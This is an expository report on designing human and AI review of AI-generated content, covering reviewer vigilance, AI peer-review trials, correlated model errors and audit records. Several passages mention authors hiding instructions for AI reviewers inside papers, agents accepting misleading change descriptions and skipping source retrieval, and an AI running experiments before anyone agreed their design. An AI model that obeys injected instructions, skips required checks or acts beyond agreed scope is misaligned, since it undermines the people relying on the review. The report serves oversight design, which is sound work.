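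The tendency to miss rare targets also occurs outside the laboratory. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, researchers inserted test cases into the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice, where about 1% of cases then involved cancer. The practice missed a larger share of cancers than six of its radiologists did in a test where cancer was much more common. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

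Source-fidelity review is more like checking whether two photographs show the same person than scanning an X-ray, because it involves comparing two things side by side. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed nearly 50% of mismatched faces when one pair in ten was a mismatch, but only 25% when half were. No study seems to have varied the defect rate in AI-written text. The nearest evidence is from the coding experiment, where participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint that vigilance fades quickly.

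Planting known targets in the workload can help people find rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and told students each time whether they had missed one, the students found more of the rare targets in the original 250. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven methods in an earlier study, only a similar one improved detection, but it also raised false alarms.

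The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. A review team that plants wrong page numbers may therefore get better at finding them without getting better at noticing when a claim omits conditions stated in its source. Airport security already projects images of weapons into scanned bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

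### Fatigue and volume

A reviewer of AI-derived content has to understand the content and keep comparing it with the AI tool's account of it. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased programmers' workload when they tried to understand code, regardless of code size or their experience. Programmers who knew the language well read more efficiently without AI, but this didn't reduce the extra load from using AI.

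*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for workload. Its 60 participants completed three Python tasks faster, more accurately and with less effort when they had AI help. But stress and fatigue built up from task to task, and the work of checking partly explained the increase. The findings probably differ because producing a working program is a different task from understanding someone else's, which is closer to a reviewer's job. Neither finding shows how many more defects a tired reviewer misses.

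Generating more content also gives reviewers more unnecessary material to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, even though 80% of messages received no reply. Better prompts increased use from 12% to 20%, but filtering out the messages that needed no reply would have saved more reading. An organisation whose reviewers' workload has doubled, like the software company that He and colleagues studied, could start with a similar filter.

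### Relying on the next reviewer

When several people check the same thing, each may make less effort because others are checking it too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Correlated misses also make extra reviewers less useful than they seem, but diffusion of responsibility is a different problem because the reviewers could find the defect if they tried harder.

Adding a second reviewer can bring no benefit if both reviewers put in less effort. One reviewer who catches 60% of defects lets 40% through. If two reviewers relax and each catch only 37%, and their misses are independent, they also let about 40% through (0.63 × 0.63). The organisation has then paid for two reviews to get the same result as one, and is likely to trust that result more.

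No controlled trial seems to have measured this in reviewers of AI-derived content. In the earlier study of seven methods, searching in pairs did not improve detection of rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite another experiment in which a second reader did help, so the evidence is mixed. Automated checks can have the same effect as a colleague. One participant in the coding experiment ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed the solution was correct.

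A sensible but untested countermeasure is to tell each reviewer which question they alone must answer, and never to suggest that a later gate will catch what they miss.

### Reviewers who don't know enough

A reviewer without the right knowledge can run a check and still not recognise what it shows. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people respectively, but the trend was statistically significant. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others, and beginners were no less confident than experts.

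The people AI helps most tend to be the least able to review its output. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that model suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased output greatly reduced the improvement. Employees who benefit most from an AI draft may therefore be the wrong people to approve it.

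Feedback on specific mistakes looks more promising than general training about AI, which didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which solutions had failed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks as often as before, but recognised more of the defects. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

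### Pressure to approve

A reviewer who rejects a draft has to explain why and may miss a deadline, while the harm from a bad approval comes later and often affects someone else. Some employers add to the pressure by rewarding volume. Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) reports that Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers' performance.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave their own estimate, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The analysis was only descriptive, and the experiment's time limit was much milder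 than the pressure of a manager waiting for a signature.

Making reviewers accountable counteracts the pressure to approve, but it also adds to their work. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), engineers described working harder because they had to answer for AI output. One said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". No trial seems to have tested ways to protect reviewers of AI content from pressure to approve.

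### Do the usual remedies work?

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is a common recommendation, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. But the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all gave their own estimates first, and they still changed more correct judgements to wrong ones (38) than wrong ones to correct (29). *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial of a related method, in which prompting medical students to question their first diagnosis failed to reduce errors. That trial predates medical advice from language models, so it is weak evidence about resisting such advice.

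*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which health professionals did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence. Most review gates are sequential, but a source-fidelity reviewer could still form a separate view by reading the polymer paper and noting its test conditions before reading the proposal's version. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for claims that would do serious harm if wrong.

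*Trusting the Tool* reports that a model's explanations can increase over-reliance on it, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can check an explanation that cites page 6 of a paper in a minute. A long argument for why a polymer should last ten years may only make the claim more persuasive.

Confidence scores have had mixed results. Mueller and colleagues showed some participants a face-recognition system's similarity score and others only its verdict of "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict were more likely to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. The system was right about every pair, and participants knew it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, yet none of them was as accurate as the system. People can trust a machine too little as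 well as too much, and just making reviewers more suspicious will increase false rejections. The traffic lights in the physicians' trial may have worked better because they pointed to particular recommendations.

There is less evidence for the simplest remedies, checklists and written reasons. Emailed reminders about a reporting checklist had little effect on journal reviewers, and there seem to be no trials of either remedy for AI-derived content. Written reasons would at least show when a reviewer had only rerun the supplied example, though a reviewer could ask a model to write them.

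Limits on review load are sensible, but extra time doesn't guarantee a better search. In Wolfe's experiments, making people wait before they answered did not stop them from missing rare targets. In the coding experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A limit is therefore most likely to help if reviewers use the time it frees for a specific test.

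### Can a required review do more harm than good?

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these policies assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the requirement may give a false sense of security. An organisation that doubts an AI system adds a human reviewer, and managers and customers then accept a system they would otherwise have refused. The reviewer misses many errors. When a missed error causes harm, the people who chose the system can blame the reviewer, whose name is on the record.

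Review does net harm if the extra use it encourages lets through more defects than the review catches. Suppose it catches 40% of defects, but a company releases twice as much AI-written material because the review is in place. Then 20% more defects reach customers than with no review (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The sensor company would also be relying too much on review if it skipped the ageing tests because an engineer was going to sign off on the proposal.

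Green's objection concerns government algorithms. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. AI agents make review harder because the reviewer sees the finished work and may know little about the steps that led to it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing output alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents as the agents work.

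One explanation is that the review is badly designed. A legal commentary on Mondaq distinguishes requiring a person to review AI output from making that review effective. The reviewer needs the source material, enough time, knowledge of the system's limits, and the practical authority to reject the output without being penalized. Its example is a reviewer who has the right to reject but must clear several hundred items by the end of the day. At 300 items in eight hours, that reviewer has 96 seconds for each.

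Some evidence suggests that review can work in good conditions. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinician checking a note usually took part in the conversation it records, so they can easily compare the two. Even then, missing information was harder to notice than wrong information.

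But authority, time and information may not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan could ignore the model, had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and could consult conventional references, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The reply is right about what reviewers need, but an organisation can't assume that meeting those needs makes its gate effective.

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that giving a person final approval is not enough to make them meaningfully responsible. Blame should depend on what the reviewer could reasonably have done. An engineer who had a day, the frame drawing and the authority to refuse, but approved the housing without checking it, is responsible for the missed defect. If the engineer had 96 seconds, most of the responsibility lies with the manager who set the quota.

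## Can AI do part of the reviewing?

AI systems can find many of the errors that reviewers look for and are cheap enough to run on every draft. They also miss errors and raise false alarms, so an organisation has to decide how much authority to give them. The evidence comes mostly from conference peer review and software, covers one gate at a time, and often concerns work written by people rather than AI. No trial appears to have tested AI reviewers within a complete four-gate system.

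### Checks, comments and approvals

An organisation can use AI in a review in three ways, which leave different work for the human reviewer.

| Use of AI | What the human reviewer sees | What the human reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks before a person reads | Only the drafts that pass | Everything the checks don't cover |
| Comments for a human reviewer | The draft and a list of possible defects | Whether each comment is right, and whether to accept the draft |
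| Approval in place of a person | Nothing, unless the system escalates the item | Which kinds of item the system may approve |

Mechanical checks suit questions with a definite answer. For the sensor housing, software could confirm that every cited paper exists and that the service life in the summary matches the one in the calculation. Similarly, a proof assistant can check a formal proof. These checks save the reviewer time, but the reviewer never sees a draft that the software wrongly rejects, so the drafter needs a way to contest a rejection.

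AI comments affect where the reviewer looks, so ten comments about the polymer may draw attention away from the metal frame. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor issues that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. Reviewers may also accept wrong comments, as the physicians in Pakistan accepted faulty diagnoses.

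If an AI system approves an item by itself, the item hasn't passed a human review gate. A person can still take responsibility for the rule that let it through.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest test of AI comments took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of a major AI conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

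The system examined each paper in five stages:

- Story: whether the paper defines its problem well and the evidence supports its main argument.
- Presentation: whether a researcher can follow it.
- Evaluations: whether the data, comparisons and statistics are adequate. The model could run code here.
- Correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right, again with code available.
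- Significance: how the work compares with published research, which the model could search for online.

The model then drafted a review, criticised its own draft against the paper, and revised it. A second model checked the reviews for problems such as offensive language or missing sections, and people inspected the ones it flagged.

To keep the AI system out of the accept decision, the organisers barred it from giving scores or recommendations, and they replaced no human reviewers. But senior committee members could read the AI reviews when they chose which papers would go on to the second phase, so the reviews could influence the outcome. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said an AI review had changed their evaluation. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews improved the decisions.

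The survey drew 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human reviews. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they had not considered. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22). About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. People chose whether to respond, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members.

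Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. It caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt to the same model. It did best on correctness (76.4%) and worst on significance (44.8%). The significance stage alone caught 53.3% of the significance errors, so the system dropped some of that stage's findings when it compiled the final review. Organisations using a similar system should let reviewers see the findings from each stage, at least for important claims.

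### AI feedback on human reviews at ICLR 2025

In 2025, the AI conference ICLR used a model to comment on the human reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 44,831 reviews. About half were eligible for feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The system looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received the suggestions privately and could ignore them.

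Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues drew those 100 from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, so the typical improvement was probably smaller. Acceptance rates did not differ statistically significantly between papers with at least one review selected for feedback (32.3%) and the others (30.8%).

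The trial shows that AI feedback can make reviews more specific, but it didn't test whether reviewers found more errors in the papers. The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. At a review gate, similar feedback could prompt a reviewer who wrote "the lifetime claim is weak" to name the missing ageing data. This would help the drafter, but not a reviewer who had overlooked the lifetime claim.

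### How many errors do models find in papers?

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They ran twelve AI reviewers on the altered preprints, and on unaltered copies to count false alarms. Their own system, Skepthical, caught 70.6% of the astrophysics errors and 76.7% of the machine-learning errors. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61.3% and 81.1%.

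The share of errors caught depended heavily on the model and its instructions. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report on an astrophysics paper, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised the coding agent Claude Code's rate from 28.8% to 61.0%, with the same model and tools. It wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers when given the detailed instructions, but only read the paper when given the short request. A record that an AI checked the content is therefore of little use unless it names the model and its instructions.

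Missing information is especially hard to detect. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. One was the removal of a paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported all measures and exclusions. The housing proposal has the same kind of fault if it never mentions sunlight. A checklist of what must be present would help, because the software could then search for each item.

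*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar catch rate across eight fields. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked an AI system's findings in published AI papers.

| Test | Errors | Best catch rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted | 63.9% | No rate reported |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 70.6% | 2.8% of flags on unaltered papers |
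| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81.1% | 13% of flags on unaltered papers |
| Litvak | 100 planted | 71% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, in eight fields | 71.6% | A leading complaint from users |
| *To Err Is Human* | 90 planted | 60.0% | 16.8% of flags on published papers |

These catch rates are higher than the 25% to 33% in the medical-journal trials, but the papers and errors were different, so the comparison doesn't show that AI outperforms people.

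A low false-alarm rate can still leave people with a lot of work. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the panel of AI judges found only 2.8% of the flags clearly false. The others were genuine or debatable, so a gate that returned every paper with a flag would probably return nearly every paper. In *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed 263 of 316 flags but considered only 86 of those mistakes substantive, about one flag in four. GPT-5.5 produced 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers to catch the 71 planted errors.

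False alarms also vary by subject. Across the leading systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, the judges rejected 30% of flags about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. So a mathematical flag should go to someone who can check it and shouldn't automatically block acceptance.

### Automated citation checkers

Biswas and colleagues checked whether the AAAI-26 system had invented references by running GPTZero's checker on 1,356 citations from 100 of the system's reviews. The checker flagged two citations as fake and eight as uncertain. People examined those ten and found only one error, a wrong venue. One of the two citations flagged as fake was a correct reference to a technical manual, which a gate with automatic rejection would have blocked.

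A checker needs to read the cited paper to tell whether it supports the claim. Zubeldia and colleagues planted citation errors that ranged from a slightly altered value to a reversed conclusion. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 46.7% of them, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical is required to retrieve and read the cited papers. Claude Code could have done so but, according to its records, never did. An organisation should therefore make retrieval compulsory and have the checker return the passage it relied on.

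In machine learning, Skepthical lost its advantage. It caught 53.3% of citation errors, while three systems that didn't have to retrieve anything caught 57.8% to 60.0%. The models' training probably covered that literature better, and more of the errors were obvious from general knowledge, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. Checking citations to an internal test report or an obscure polymer study is more like the astrophysics case. Even when it had the source, the best checker missed about half the errors, so a human source-fidelity reviewer still has to compare important claims with their sources.

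### Real bugs in code

Known bugs in code are a better test of AI reviewers than planted errors, because researchers can trace a bug to the change that introduced it and check whether an AI reviewer would have caught it. Recent results differ widely.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on 174 defects from open-source Python projects. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that chooses a tool by whether developers like its comments could easily pick one that misses most bugs.

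Yang and colleagues assembled 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of them within its first five comments, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. These models were newer than those in the other test and could search the whole code base. Half the bugs may also have been easier to find, because human reviewers had caught them before the change was merged.

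Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that people discovered only after merging. It would have caught many bugs that reviewers missed, but using it in place of reviewers would have let through about a fifth of the bugs they caught. These figures don't show whether Opus 5 or human reviewers find more bugs overall, because Yang and colleagues selected the bugs according to whether reviewers had caught or missed them.

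Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Agents also did worse on large, varied changes. Companies should test a tool on their own past bugs before relying on a public score.

### When the checker repeats the author's mistake

An AI checker may have learned the same error as the AI that wrote the draft, or may misread the question in the same way. As an invented example, suppose a draft contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and the checker passes 95% of the correct ones. If it catches 70% of the wrong claims, it passes the other 30, and 3.4% of the approved claims are wrong. But if both AIs have learned the same errors on 60 of the wrong claims, and the checker catches 70% of the other 40, it passes 72 wrong claims. The check then lowers the error rate only from 10% to 7.8%.

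Models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

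Using a model from another company helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that, in the first dataset, sharing a provider raised agreement on errors by only about two percentage points once they adjusted for accuracy. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even across companies. When they used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

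Having several models vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

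Pooling findings works better than voting on them. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, combining six models raised the catch rate from 71.6% to 83.3%. Pooling similarly raised Litvak's catch rate from 71% to 93%. As with human reviewers, pooling prevents the majority from outvoting one valid objection, but it also accumulates false alarms.

None of these studies directly measures how often a model misses errors in its own drafts. Planted errors may understate the problem because a model inserts them on instruction, whereas a model drafting a report may also judge its own mistake to be correct. Until someone tests this, agreement between an AI author and an AI checker deserves little weight unless the checker used evidence that the author didn't have. For the housing, that evidence could be the full polymer paper, the frame drawing or a fresh calculation.

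The checker should also work from the buyer's original request, not the author's summary of it. Yang and colleagues found cases in which agents accepted misleading descriptions of a code change. The same description can also mislead a different model.

### Should an AI verdict ever be final?

*Position* (Wei, Holt and colleagues, 2026) argues for AI assistance throughout peer review but concludes that AI "cannot yet be trusted as a standalone gatekeeper". *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole research process, argues that AI produces plausible work faster than it can show that the work is correct, and that people should keep responsibility for judgement. Pereira and colleagues advise against letting review agents decide which code to merge.

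The catch rates support this view for consequential content, since even the best systems miss a fifth to a third of known errors in most of these tests. If the AI's verdict were final, authors would also have a stronger reason to write for the model. The AAAI-26 team kept its prompts secret partly because authors might tailor papers to them or hide instructions to the model in the text. An AI system also can't take responsibility for accepting a housing that later cracks.

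The organisation needs to limit the number of AI comments, rank them by severity, and require each one to point to evidence, so that the reviewer can use them. The reviewer should record what they did about each serious comment. They should never treat the absence of a comment as a pass, because the systems are bad at detecting omissions.

The main argument for automatic acceptance is that it lets people spend their time where it does the most good. Suppose a company makes 1,000 small, easily reversible code changes, of which 20 are faulty. An AI reviewer catches 14 of the faults and wrongly flags 49 sound changes. At ten minutes per change, a person needs 10.5 hours to review the 63 flagged changes, compared with 167 hours to review all 1,000. Six faults escape, but even if human review would have caught them all, automatic acceptance saves time overall unless the average escaped fault causes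 more than about 26 hours of work.

That calculation fails if one fault could injure someone or force the company to replace a thousand housings. Automatic acceptance is therefore reasonable only under fairly strict conditions:

- The organisation defines eligible items in advance by the worst harm they could do, and doesn't let the AI system classify its own work.
- Each item is small, affects little else and is easy to undo.
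- The organisation has measured misses and false alarms on its own material, and repeats the test when the model or its instructions change.
- Flagged and uncertain items go to a person, who also checks a random sample of the accepted ones.
- A named person approves the rule and can suspend it.

Correcting a misspelt word in the sensor's help page could qualify, but no change to the housing's temperature or lifetime claims should.

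## What should the review record and version history contain?

The review record and version history should show which version the company accepted, what evidence the reviewers had, who made the decision and why, and any later changes. If a sensor housing cracks in its third winter, after everyone who reviewed it has left the company, an engineer needs this information to tell whether the reviewers overlooked the problem, accepted the risk or approved a different housing.

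Advice on review records and version histories comes from proposals, worked examples and older rules for making medicines, not from a complete four-gate system. There seems to be no trial showing that better records lead to fewer defects. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes an elaborate system that seals each version and logs every refusal, but does not claim that this improves the research. In the project that the paper followed from the start, a test fixed in advance returned "No-Go", and the project's own stopping rule, applied against its operators, halted the work.

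### The fields

| Group | What to record |
|---|---|
| Content | Version number, file, hash and the date the version was frozen |
| Drafting | Model and release, prompt, settings, tools and the person who ran them |
| Sources | A saved copy of each source, or its exact edition and the passage used |
| Claim register | Each claim with its evidence, status and approver |
| Reviewer | Name, relevant knowledge and any stake in the outcome |
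| Checks | What the reviewer checked and how, and what nobody checked |
| Defects | Each fault, the change that fixed it and the person who confirmed the fix |
| Dissent | Any objection that remains, in the objector's own words |
| Decision | The verdict, the reason, the purpose it covers and the date it expires |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one comma produces a completely different code, so anyone can check whether today's file is the one the reviewer saw. A matching hash doesn't show that the content is right, and the hash can change even when the words haven't, because saving a PDF again can alter hidden data such as the date.

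The record should include the model's output as well as its name, because the same prompt can produce different text the next day. *Stay traceable*, guidance from Frontiers, recommends logging prompts, model names, version numbers and dates, but doesn't require the output to be exactly reproducible. Some providers offer only a general model name, which they reassign to each new release. SQLServerCentral's *How to Store AI Output in SQL Server* advises recording that name and any available release details, but not claiming to know exactly which model ran.

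*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing AI-assisted research, would also have the record list the consequential choices an AI agent made. In the housing proposal, the system might have assumed an average temperature of 25 °C on the mast, which a reviewer who saw only the final lifetime figure could easily miss.

People probably most often leave out of the record the checks that nobody made. If the entry is just "sources checked", a later reader may assume that the reviewer opened all forty sources when they opened only six. An expiry date is also easy to forget, but a sign-off based on this year's evidence may not deserve much trust in five years.

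### Claims, choices and corrections

Three recent proposals would record different things. In Paper Pilot, Jha and colleagues keep a 13-field record of each claim. The fields identify the claim, give its exact wording and type, and classify it as a fact, inference, assumption or placeholder. They also link it to a citation, file or computer run, and store its approval status, approval time, revision history and any remaining risk. A claim can't pass the claim gate without a classification, an identifier for its evidence and the owner's approval status. A separate ten-field log covers each round of drafting, including the AI reviewer's comments and the owner's decision.

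This is a good basis for a claim register, but it has gaps. The approver field holds a role, such as "manuscript owner", although the description mentions the approver's identity. Neither list has a field for the reviewer's competence, conflicts of interest, or checks that nobody performed. The current version also relies on prompts and on people maintaining the tables correctly, so no software blocks a claim whose fields are empty.

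A claim register also can't show what the authors left out. If an AI system persuades researchers to study heat instead of moisture, every claim about heat may be well supported, but the register won't record how that choice was made. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, *PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026) proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check such choices. AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, but journals ask researchers to disclose only that they used AI, not which choices it shaped.

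The UC OSPO Network, a group of open-source offices at the University of California, reviewed 547 environmental-science papers and found evidence that supports his complaint. Papers that used language models routinely named the model but almost never recorded which analytical approaches it had suggested, or which of these the researchers accepted or rejected. The network has an interest in finding this gap because it offers its own recording protocol.

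Eigner and colleagues instead record how the person and the AI corrected each other. Their "correction ledger" counts the turns in which either one changed the next technical step, the scope or the conditions for acceptance, and lists changes of language or format separately. Suppose an engineer tells the AI system that the frame is aluminium, the system points out that a test plan omits the sensor's weight, and the engineer asks for shorter sentences. The ledger would count one correction in each direction and list the request for shorter sentences separately.

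For turns that changed the direction of the work, their report quotes the decisive words and states what the person and the AI each contributed. It gives no overall "AI share" because a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of generated code and a final approval have no common unit. It gives the count both with and without borderline turns. Such a record can also expose faults that the finished work doesn't show, such as an AI system running experiments before anyone had agreed on their design.

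Unlike Trattner's record, the ledger is compiled from a finished conversation. That works if the whole conversation is saved, but it misses decisions made outside it. For most companies, the claim register should come first because reviewers accept or reject claims. A short list of the AI's consequential choices would help the scientific-accuracy reviewer and take little time. The ledger seems most useful when people need to know who contributed what, as in a journal article. Eigner and colleagues have not yet applied the ledger to their own worked example.

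### When does an edit reopen a gate?

A sign-off covers one exact version of a file. If anyone changes the file afterwards, its hash no longer matches that of the signed-off version, and someone has to decide which review gates to repeat. SQLServerCentral's example, a system that drafts replies to support tickets, applies this rule in a database that can link each review decision to a specific revision and keeps the AI's original draft when a person edits it.

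The organisation should keep old versions, including rejected ones, so that reviewers can recognise a reworded resubmission. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a research agent can only add to its run records. These include every human input and the plans the agent committed before each experiment. A single program regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model, so a reviewer can test part of the record. DADR, a format for recording decisions in data analysis, likewise lets people supersede an accepted decision.

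This table suggests which gates to reopen after common edits:

| Edit | Source fidelity | Scientific accuracy | Engineering | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake | No | No | No | No |
| Polish the wording of a claim | Yes | If the meaning changes | If the meaning changes | If the meaning changes |
| Add or replace a source | Yes | Yes | If the design relies on it | If a check relies on it |
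| Remove a retracted source | Yes | Yes | If the design relies on it | If a check relies on it |
| Change a material, dimension or connection | If a cited claim depends on it | If a scientific claim depends on it | Yes | Yes |
| Change a requirement | No | If the question changes | Yes | Yes |
| Change a test, its data or its sample | If the text reports the result | If the conclusion changes | If the design relies on it | Yes |
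| Use the content for a new purpose | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regenerate the draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The drafter shouldn't decide alone that an edit is harmless. Software can list every difference between two versions, and a second person can confirm that only the spelling changed. This check matters most for deletions. Paper Pilot rechecks additions and forbids revisions that remove an uncertainty label without approval or turn an assumption into a fact, but somebody has to notice such changes.

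When a gate is reopened, the reviewer can check only the changed claims and whatever depends on them, provided the record shows those dependencies. *TRACE* gives the example of an error in code that also builds other tables in the same paper, so the error may affect results the researcher never checked. *TRACE* also proposes keeping exploratory drafts separate from work that others rely on. Material moves between the two only at defined points, and the record shows its origin, its version and who admitted it.

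### A complete record for the sensor housing

In this fictitious record, four reviewers examined version 1 at the same time. The company froze each version before review and kept both.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| File | proposal-v1.pdf | proposal-v2.pdf |
| SHA-256, first characters | 7c1e04d9 | b92fa836 |
| Frozen on | 2 March 2027 | 10 May 2027 |
| Drafting | Model release 2027-01-18, prompt 1, no tools | Same release, prompt 2, access to the evidence files |
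| Person who ran the model | Tove Lindqvist, product manager | Tove Lindqvist |
| Evidence on file | Polymer paper, frame drawing, lifetime calculation, requirements 1, laboratory report 1 | Polymer paper, frame drawing, requirements 2, laboratory report 2 |
| Purpose | General sale | Pilot batch of 20 housings |
| Decision | Returned on 8 March | Accepted on 14 May |

The claim register keeps the old wording beside the new:

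| Claim | Version 1 | Version 2 | Evidence | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | "The polymer withstands 120 °C" (partly supported) | "Strips of the polymer showed no visible distortion after six hours at 120 °C in dry air" (supported) | Polymer paper, page 6 | Ana Ruiz |
| C2 | "Moisture does not affect the polymer" (contradicted) | "Strips of the polymer swelled after a week in water" (supported) | Polymer paper, page 8 | Ana Ruiz |
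| C3 | "The housing will last ten years" (unsupported) | Withdrawn | None | None |
| C4 | "The loaded shelf sags by less than 1 mm after 1,000 hours at 120 °C" (not tested) | "The empty housing kept its shape for 1,000 hours at 120 °C" (supported) | Laboratory report 2 | Samuel Adeyemi |

The defect list explains why the reviewers returned version 1. Each reviewer confirmed the correction at their own gate.

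| Defect in version 1 | Gate | Correction in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 omitted the six hours and the dry air | Source fidelity | New wording |
| C2 contradicted its source | Source fidelity | New wording |
| C3 had no evidence on sunlight or moisture, which meets a no-pass criterion | Scientific accuracy | No lifetime figure anywhere in the proposal |
| Bolts held the polymer at both ends, so it would stretch in the cold | Engineering | A slot at one end, with 0.7 mm of travel each way |
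| The laboratory tested the shelf without the sensor's weight | Verification | Sensor mounted on the frame, requirements 2 approved by the buyer, and a new 1,000-hour test of the slotted housing |

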